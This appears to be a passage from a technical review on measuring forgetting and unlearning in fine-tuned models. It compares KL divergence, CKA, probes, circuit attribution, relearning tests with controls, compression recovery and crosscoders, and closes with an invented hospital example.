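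The results on the classes that the networks were supposed to keep are a closer parallel to ordinary fine-tuning. On those classes, SCRUB slightly raised accuracy but lowered similarity to the retrained networks from 0.92 to 0.82. The linear classifier still identified 98.1 percent of the images, the same as before unlearning, so the representation changed considerably without losing the information needed for the task.

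Yong and colleagues then trained the networks on five airplane images and counted how many passes over these images they needed to recognise 90 percent of unseen airplanes. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached this level, after 44 to 48 passes. The SSD networks reached it in all three runs, after 25 to 35 passes, and the POUR-D networks in two of three, after 15 or 16. The SSD and POUR-D networks also kept much more of their accuracy on other classes than the retrained networks did. The retrained networks saw the same five images, so the faster recovery suggests that SSD and POUR-D had left useful traces of what the networks had learned about airplanes.

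SCRUB recovered after only four or five passes, but its accuracy on all other classes fell to zero, as it would if the network labelled every image an airplane. Its fast recovery is therefore poor evidence that it had retained information about airplanes. Amnesiac never recovered within the allowed training, even though the linear classifier could still identify three quarters of the airplanes from its representations. Information can remain readable in a representation without making relearning quick.

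### Measuring a circuit after unlearning

For language models, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, propose a direct measure of what happens to the circuit behind the unwanted knowledge. They first estimate how much each connection e in the base model contributes to preferring the right answer over a wrong one. Call this contribution s_e. After unlearning, they estimate it again for the same connections and compute the circuit attribution divergence (CAD):

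CAD = Σ | s_e(base) − s_e(unlearned) | / Σ | s_e(base) |, summed over the circuit's connections.

When head masks come from separate searches, differences between them may reflect an unstable search rather than a change in the model. CAD avoids part of this problem by tracking one fixed set of connections. It is 0 if no contribution changes and 1 if every contribution disappears. Sadhu and colleagues therefore interpret a value near 1 as a dismantled circuit and a higher value as a sign that contributions have reversed.

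The formula alone doesn't support that reading, because CAD, like Chen and colleagues' circuit distance, also grows when a circuit becomes stronger. Doubling every contribution gives a CAD of 1, the same as setting them all to zero, and tripling them gives 2, the same as reversing every sign.

Sadhu and colleagues tested CAD with their unlearning method, MANSU, which changes only the MLP layers that contribute most to the unwanted answers. They applied MANSU to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. As controls, they repeated the procedure on randomly chosen layers and on the layers that contributed least.

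| Layers changed | CAD | Accuracy on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 76.3% |
| Highest contribution | 1.143 | 43.0% |
| Random | 0.743 | 50.0% |
| Lowest contribution | 0.511 | 55.1% |

CAD depends on which layers the method changes, as a useful measure of a circuit should. But about 65 percent of the full score remains when the layers are chosen at random. The three versions also didn't forget equally, so part of the fall in CAD may reflect weaker unlearning. The control also used only one random set of layers. A further control could fine-tune the base model on harmless text to measure CAD without any attempt at unlearning.

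A different method, SimNPO, produced the highest CAD of all, 1.979, in a test of how much Harry Potter text the same Llama model remembered. It also changed activations outside the circuit by an average of 110 percent of their original size, compared with 10 percent for MANSU. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this as broad damage rather than targeted erasure, so they ask for a high CAD together with little change outside the circuit.

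MANSU's result shows that this combination doesn't prove the knowledge is gone either. On the biology questions, CAD was high and activations outside the circuit changed by only 14 percent, but the model still answered 43 percent correctly. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so about a third of the model's original advantage over guessing survived. The remaining knowledge may depend on other connections, or on the same ones working in a different way.

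For five of the other methods, the published CAD values equal the average change in activations inside the circuit to three decimal places in all 40 combinations of method, model and dataset, even though the two quantities have different formulas. Sadhu and colleagues say the two track the same effect, but such exact agreement is hard to explain unless the code computed one from the other. The value of 1.979 is among these results, so it needs an independent check.

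A low CAD is easier to interpret when behaviour has changed. LUNAR, which redirects activations by editing a single matrix outside the circuit, reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 76.3 to 62.1 percent with a CAD of only 0.041. The outputs got worse while the measured circuit barely changed, as we would expect from suppression.

### Answers that return after compression

Developers often compress a language model before release by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of levels, such as 16 for four-bit weights. Rounding adds no subject knowledge, so if a model answers better afterwards, it must already have stored something that helped.

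In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Qwen-3-8B shows the clearest recovery. It answered 53.7 percent of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning and 27.0 percent after SimNPO, which is close to chance. After compression, it answered 40.3 percent correctly. With a variant of SimNPO, compression raised accuracy similarly, from 33.3 to 44.3 percent. Someone who tested only the uncompressed models would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone.

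Other recoveries were small or absent. When Llama unlearned the biology material by gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the old answers less likely, compression raised its accuracy from 26.0 to 31.0 percent. Sampling noise could explain some of the rise, since a score near 30 percent has a standard error of about 2.6 points even with 300 questions. For gradient ascent on Qwen's cybersecurity questions, one table lists a recovery of 1.7 points, but another lists 23.3. Sadhu and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and colleagues that found recovery of up to 83 percent.

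They attribute the recoveries to the small size of the updates. Gradient ascent changed a typical weight in Llama by about a 700th of the smallest gap between levels, so they argue that rounding erases the change. This is only partly right, because an update of that size still pushes roughly one weight in 700 over a rounding boundary, and that weight then moves by a whole step. On average the update survives, but with a lot of added noise, which may be why recovery is usually partial and sometimes doesn't happen.

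Sadhu and colleagues didn't run relearning tests, but they cite Xu and colleagues, who found that language models that seemed to have forgotten something regained their original behaviour after minimal fine-tuning. As with the airplanes, the speed of recovery is most informative when compared with how quickly a model that never had the knowledge learns it. Retraining a large language model from scratch for that comparison is usually too expensive.

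Forward KL on the cybersecurity questions would probably be large if measured from the base model, as it is when a model merely stops using a skill, but it might be small if measured from a model that had never learned the material. We couldn't tell from either measurement that compression could bring some of the answers back.

### What a small KL can guarantee

A small KL limits behavioural forgetting on the prompts it covers. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can differ between two models by at most √(KL/2). If the average KL over whole answers to an old task's prompts is 0.02 nats, the tuned model's expected accuracy on that task can differ from the base model's by at most 10 percentage points. A small average KL per token doesn't give this guarantee for long answers, because KL adds up over the tokens.

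Low KL is only a weak guarantee for rare behaviour. If the base model does something in one answer out of 10,000, fine-tuning can make it a billion times rarer while adding only about 0.002 nats to forward KL. Forward KL can also be small when fine-tuning adds a new behaviour. If the tuned model does something in 1 percent of its answers that the base model never did, and the relative proportions of its other answers stay the same, forward KL is only 0.01 nats. Reverse KL would be infinite, so measuring both directions can reveal changes that one direction misses.

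The average KL can also be small when the outputs change a lot on a few prompts, so it helps to check the largest values separately. If 1,000 randomly drawn prompts all have a KL of zero, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of prompts from the same source have a nonzero KL. This bound doesn't apply to prompts from other sources, such as old tasks when the sample comes from the new one.

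The exact theorem has the same restriction. Suppose two models agree perfectly on every English prompt, and English prompts are varied enough to meet the diversity condition. Their final representations of English text must then be the same up to a linear map, but their representations of French text could differ in any way.

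## Which tests reveal internal change, and how should they be combined with KL?

The main tests for internal change examine a model's activations, its answers to unusual prompts, or what happens when it is trained again. All of them can give misleading results, and most mean little without a baseline, such as the score of a model that never had the skill.

### Comparing activations

To compare two models' representations, researchers run both models on the same inputs and record the activations at one layer. Let X hold the base model's activations, with one row per input and one column per dimension, and let Y hold the tuned model's. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a measure of how similar they are. After subtracting each column's average, the usual linear form is

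CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score lies between 0 and 1. It is high when inputs that have similar activations in the base model also have similar activations in the tuned model. A nearest-neighbour variant, CKNNA, counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models, so the distances between unrelated inputs matter less. Shenfeld and colleagues used this variant for their scores of 0.94 for RL and 0.56 for SFT.

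Both scores ignore rotations and uniform scaling of the whole representation, but they change when some directions are stretched more than others, even though the next layer could undo the stretching. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They prove that an index which ignores every invertible linear map can't distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. They also point out that training depends on the scale of different directions.

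CKA can therefore overstate or understate damage. Suppose a layer encodes 100 independent features with equal variance. If fine-tuning multiplies one feature by ten, CKA drops to 0.20, although the model has lost no information. If fine-tuning instead deletes that feature, CKA is still 0.995.

Similar errors occur outside toy examples. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows mathematically that rescaling or duplicating features can lower linear CKA between networks that otherwise correspond exactly. CKA can also understate change. In an image model, *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) found that activations in the later part of the network changed only slightly by CKA, but these small changes severely affected what the network computed.

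The number of inputs also affects CKA. For two unrelated sets of random activations with p dimensions and n inputs, linear CKA is about p/(n + p). At Qwen2.5-3B's width of 2,048 dimensions, that is 0.67 with 1,000 inputs and 0.02 with 100,000. Real activations have more structure than random numbers, so it is safer to measure the baseline directly by shuffling the rows of Y so the inputs no longer match, then recomputing CKA.

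CKA also depends on the choice of text and layer. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) reports only changes in CKA within a fixed evaluation set, because the absolute values depend on the set. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) computes CKA at every layer of four fine-tuned models and finds the largest changes in the later layers. For such models, a score from the last layer alone would probably exaggerate the overall change.

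### A rotation that restored lost answers

Even a CKA of exactly 1 doesn't guarantee that a model still works. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) trained OLMo-1B to sort 32 numbered objects into "red" and "blue", then taught it a second set of assignments. On the 16 test objects, a single update during the second task raised the loss on the first task from 0.086 to 0.376 nats and reduced accuracy from 100 to 50 percent, no better than guessing.

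They used the other 16 objects to fit a rotation that moved the first layer's activations after the update back towards their values before it. They then applied this rotation to the test objects' first-layer activations and ran the remaining layers as usual. The loss fell to 0.110 nats and accuracy returned to 100 percent. Four random rotations hardly changed the loss.

A rotation preserves every length and distance, so the rotated and unrotated activations have a CKA of 1. Yet the model answered perfectly with one set and at chance with the other. The later layers' fixed weights respond to particular directions, so rotating the activations changes these layers' output without changing CKA. On average, the rotated activations were even slightly further from the original ones than the unrotated activations.

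This was an unusual case. Ruscio and colleagues picked the update after inspecting the training run, and a rotation fitted the same way one update earlier increased the loss. At other points in training and in Pythia models, rotations helped less, inconsistently or not at all. One clear example is enough to show that preserved geometry doesn't guarantee preserved function, but it is weak evidence of how often rotations cause forgetting.

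### Reading information with a probe

Linear probes, such as the linear classifiers in the grammar and airplane experiments, predict something about the input from a frozen model's activations. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, used probes to define a measure for image networks:

representation forgetting = accuracy of a probe trained on the old activations − accuracy of a new probe trained on the current activations,

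with both probes tested on the old task. They explain the idea with a network whose features someone has shuffled before they reach the final classifier. The network now fails completely, but the features are as useful as before, and a new probe would be just as accurate. In their experiments, ordinary fine-tuning often caused a large fall in accuracy but a much smaller fall in probe accuracy. Probes also show whether a change in the representation helped or harmed the old task, which CKA can't do.

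Later work also suggests that useful features can survive forgetting. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), a network's accuracy on its first task fell from 54.8 percent to zero during later training. Training a new final layer on the frozen network restored accuracy to 41.5 percent.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, used a sparse autoencoder to track individual features in an image network. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active on any one input. They trained it on the network's activations after one task, then ran it on activations recorded after later tasks. Many features seemed to have disappeared, but a large share of them became active again when the researchers first applied a linear map fitted to turn the new activations back into the old ones. That share fell somewhat as the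 network learned more tasks.

The categories in that study tend to count features as surviving, though. A feature counts as "lost" only if the linear map fails to revive it and a probe for it has an F1 score of zero, meaning that the probe never correctly detects it. Even a probe that guessed at random would usually score above zero, which is enough to keep the feature from being counted as lost. The probes' F1 scores are therefore more informative than the categories.

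A probe can also succeed when the model no longer uses the information, for instance because attention heads have stopped carrying it to the answer. Researchers can test whether the model still uses the information by pushing the activations along the direction the probe relies on and checking whether the model's answer changes.

The probe may even have learned the task itself. A linear probe with 2,048 inputs can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 examples, so only its accuracy on unseen examples is informative. That accuracy also needs a baseline, because a probe could identify 45 percent of the airplanes from the activations of the image networks that had never trained on airplanes.

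A quicker test applies the model's output matrix directly to a middle layer's activations, so there is no probe to train. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* cautions that this measures how easily the output can be recovered from that layer, not how much the representation has changed.

### Relearning, with a control

As with the airplanes, relearning speed means little without a comparison with fresh learning. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, built this comparison into the experiment. Zhou gave Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", under three conditions:

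- The model learned the fact.
- The model saw the name and the answer in separate sentences, but never the link between them.
- The model learned a wrong element for Myrorak.

Each fact appeared in every condition, but in a different copy of the model each time. Zhou then trained all the copies on the same stream of other facts for 100 steps. Next, Zhou taught each copy the correct fact and tracked the log-odds of the right answer among eight candidates over the first 16 updates.

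Copies that had once learned the fact gained 0.177 nats more than copies that had seen only the separate pieces, and the difference was positive in all three random seeds. Copies with the wrong answer had no advantage (−0.002 nats), so practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element doesn't seem to explain the result.

The effect was small in practical terms. The model needed about four updates to learn a fact it had never seen, and earlier learning saved about 0.7 of an update, or 18 percent. Someone who saw the model relearn forgotten facts in three updates might conclude that it had retained them, but it learns new facts almost as quickly.

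The copies that had learned the facts hadn't fully forgotten them, so they also started relearning slightly ahead, by about 0.4 nats. Their advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference in starting point, although the adjustment partly relies on extrapolation. The savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250, while the gap in behaviour between taught and untaught facts shrank and then widened. Over that range, the amount of forgetting in the outputs didn't indicate how much of the earlier learning remained. KL on the same questions probably wouldn't have indicated it any better.

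A control is harder to arrange for a broad skill. *Lost but not erased* (2026) arranged one for speech recognition by comparing models that had switched from one language to another with models that had only learned the second. The researchers counted the training steps each model needed to reach a set accuracy in the first language. They also swapped blocks of layers between the two kinds of model to locate any advantage.

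No such twin exists for a large pretrained model. One substitute is to teach the base model invented facts before fine-tuning and withhold a matched set as controls. This measures how well the planted facts survive, but they may be more fragile than knowledge that appeared thousands of times in the pretraining data.

### Asking in a different way

Some output tests can also reveal what a model has retained. The cheapest is to look only at the old answers. If a model used to reply "positive" or "negative" and now replies with something else, the loss on the right answer splits into two parts:

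−log p(right answer) = −log p(right answer, given one of the old answers) − log p(any old answer).

The first part measures how well the model still distinguishes between the old answers, and the second measures how rarely it gives either of them. Ruscio and colleagues measured both in 18 runs in which small language models learned to classify sentiment and then news topics. The combined probability of the old answers fell in every run, but in 16 runs the model became better at choosing between them.

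In three runs of Pythia-410M where the new task used different answer words, sentiment accuracy fell from 84–88 percent to zero. Of the two old answers, the model still gave the higher probability to the right one 63, 78 and 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Comparing the two old answers uses the same probabilities as KL, so it adds almost no computation.

Another test measures the probability the model gives to a statement of a fact, instead of asking a question about it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model facts one after another by repeating statements of them. When the model could no longer give a fact in answer to any test question, a sentence stating that fact still kept about 69 percent of the log-probability it had originally gained. Most of the wrong answers named the newest fact. The earlier facts had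 left a clear trace, but a high probability for a sentence does not show that the model can use the fact it states.

Rewording the question or adding a few worked examples to the prompt can bring back a skill that the model no longer uses by default. If the examples don't contain the answers, recovery is strong evidence that the model retained the skill. But if the model could learn the skill from the examples alone, researchers also need to test the same prompt on a model that never had it.

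### Shared dictionaries of features

Probes and prompts test only the skills that researchers chose to include. Model diffing looks for differences between the base and tuned models without choosing a skill first. The simplest version runs both models on the same text and subtracts one model's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that, after narrow fine-tuning, these differences contain traces of what the model learned. Those traces don't show what the model forgot.

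A crosscoder, which *SharedSAE* (2026) describes as the standard instrument for model diffing, learns one dictionary of features for both models. In the version that *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sets out, an encoder matrix E for each model turns its activations x into feature strengths, and the crosscoder averages them:

u = ½ ( E_base x_base + E_tuned x_tuned ).

It keeps only the largest strengths, sets the rest to zero, and calls the result z. A decoder matrix D for each model then reconstructs that model's activations as D_base z and D_tuned z. Each feature i has a vector d_i in each decoder, and the relative lengths of these vectors show which model the feature belongs to:

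R_i = ‖d_i,base‖ / ( ‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,tuned‖ ).

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models share the feature. A value near 1 suggests that only the base model has it, so fine-tuning may have removed it.

It is only a candidate, because the rule is noisy. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) warns that many features with a one-sided score represent concepts both models have. For instance, the dictionary might split one shared concept into two features and assign one to each model. To avoid this, some crosscoders reserve a set of features for each model in advance. Transcoder adapters instead model the change in what the MLP layers compute, so every feature corresponds by construction to a change from fine-tuning.

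A feature found by any method needs a causal check. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used steering, adding a feature's direction to the activations and observing how the model behaves. For forgetting, the natural test is to add a base-only feature back into the tuned model and see whether the old skill improves.

### Testing many skills at once

Before looking inside a model, it makes sense to find out which skills have changed. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) combines 28 benchmarks into a suite of about 19,300 test items. It sorts the results into what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats.

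They give the example of a Qwen model with 80 billion weights, fine-tuned on legal data. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, rose by 0.4 percent, and its score on IFEval rose by 0.7 percent. Someone who ran only those two tests would have seen no forgetting, but the model's multilingual robustness had fallen by 16.4 percent.

The categories also help interpret KL. After SFT on legal data, the Gemma models' verbosity fell by 39 percent on average, while their scores for knowledge and skills fell by 11 percent. Much shorter answers can produce a large KL even if the model could still write long ones. So a change in default behaviour suggests a new habit if competence stays stable. But Thede and colleagues measure competence from outputs too, so even a drop in competence scores might be recoverable.

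### A working procedure

Together, these tests suggest an order of work in which the expensive ones come last and only where they could change a decision.

1. Before training, fix three sets of prompts: one from the new task, one from old tasks, and one of unrelated text.
2. After training, measure forward and reverse KL on each set, and look at the largest values as well as the average.
3. Score the old tasks, and record which individual questions the model gets right.
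4. Where scores have fallen, test recovery. Start with restricted answers, reworded questions and worked examples, then run a relearning test with a control. For factual recall, removing the top direction of each weight update, as Palit and colleagues did, is another option.
5. Where scores have held but a hidden loss would be serious, test representations or circuits.
6. Compare every internal score with repeated runs and a random baseline.

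The unrelated text is meant to reveal changes outside the listed tasks. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes forgetting to drift on the kind of text used in pretraining, which is another reason to include unrelated text, but the paper's evidence comes mostly from experiments with models of up to 46 million weights.

Results for individual questions matter because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others in the overall accuracy. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports retention, the share of initially correct answers that stay correct after training. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning, but 15 of the original 70 are now wrong and 15 others are now right. Accuracy is unchanged, but retention is 55 out of 70, or 79 percent.

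Repeated runs are necessary to measure how much models differ because of random seed alone. Zhou had planned to treat two models as equivalent if the Jensen–Shannon distance between their outputs, a symmetric relative of KL, was below 0.03. But models with the same training history and different seeds were 0.040 apart, so a rerun with a new seed would have failed the test. Internal scores, including head masks and circuit attribution divergence, also need to be compared across seeds.

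### A hypothetical case

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to write discharge letters and wants the model to keep its ability to convert drug doses. The numbers here are invented. The base model answers 90 percent of 500 dose questions correctly. Either of two groups of attention heads can do the conversion alone, so the model still scores 88 percent with the first group disabled. Four fine-tuning runs produce the models in this table.

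| | Dose conversion intact inside | Dose conversion damaged inside |
|---|---|---|
| Low old-task KL (0.02 nats per answer) | Model A: 90% correct; 88% with the first group of heads disabled | Model B: 89% correct; 15% with the first group disabled |
| High old-task KL (2.5 nats per answer) | Model C: 12% correct; 86% with worked examples; relearns in 10 updates | Model D: 12% correct; 16% with worked examples; relearns in 95 updates |

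A matched model that never learned dose conversion needs 100 updates to learn it and scores 15 percent with the same worked examples.

KL and ordinary scores separate the two rows but not the two columns. Worked examples can identify C and require only another 500 answers. They can't establish that D has lost the skill, since a better prompt might still elicit it. The relearning test makes it much more likely that D has lost the skill, because D learns it almost as slowly as the control model, which never had it. The test takes one short training run for each model, but finding or training a suitable control could take far more work than either run.

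Telling A from B requires an intervention. Fine-tuning has ruined B's second group of heads, but its outputs don't show this because the first group still produces the right answers. Disabling the first group exposes the loss. As a baseline, the hospital should also disable random groups of the same size, which ought to make little difference in either model. Disabling heads takes only one more round of questions. Most of the work is in finding the right groups in the base model and repeating the search enough times to be confident that they are stable.

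The hospital could run an easier test without knowing the circuit. It would briefly fine-tune copies of A, B and the base model on unrelated text, then test dose conversion again. If B dropped to 40 percent while A and the base model stayed near 88 percent, B's skill would be more fragile, although the result wouldn't identify the cause. CKA might not help here, because C could score low due to harmless stretching, and B could score near 1 because the damaged heads account for little of the variance.

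A crosscoder might find B's missing features without anyone naming the skill in advance, but it takes much more computation. To measure KL in both directions on three sets of 500 prompts, with 200-token answers, each model processes about 600,000 answer tokens. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. Collecting that many takes roughly 80 times as much computation as the KL measurement, before training the crosscoder itself. For a model that only drafts letters, the hospital could reasonably stop after the KL and benchmark results. If the model will also calculate doses, or if further fine-tuning is planned, separating A from B is worth the extra work.
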